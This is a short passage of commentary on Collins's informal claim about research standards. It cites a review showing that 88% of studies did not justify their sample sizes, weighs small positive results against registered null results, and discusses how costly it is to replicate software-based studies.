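Two papers can't refute a claim about a whole field, and Collins acknowledges exceptions. His evidence is informal, since he did not draw a systematic sample of papers or publish a count. But in the review by Peters and Carman, 88% of studies did not justify their sample size, which lends his claim some support.

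His default is sensible for surprising positive results from small studies, which are most likely to be exaggerated, but it shouldn't be applied equally to every result. A registered null result with a narrow interval, like that of Recchia and colleagues, deserves more belief than a borderline gain among 12 people, even before anyone repeats it.

Collins doubts that the field will have a replication crisis of its own, because rebuilding someone else's software costs too much. He expects practitioners to run their own tests and discard what doesn't work. The company could make its study much cheaper to repeat by publishing the recorded cases and the two templates that turn them into screens, because another team would then need only new reviewers.
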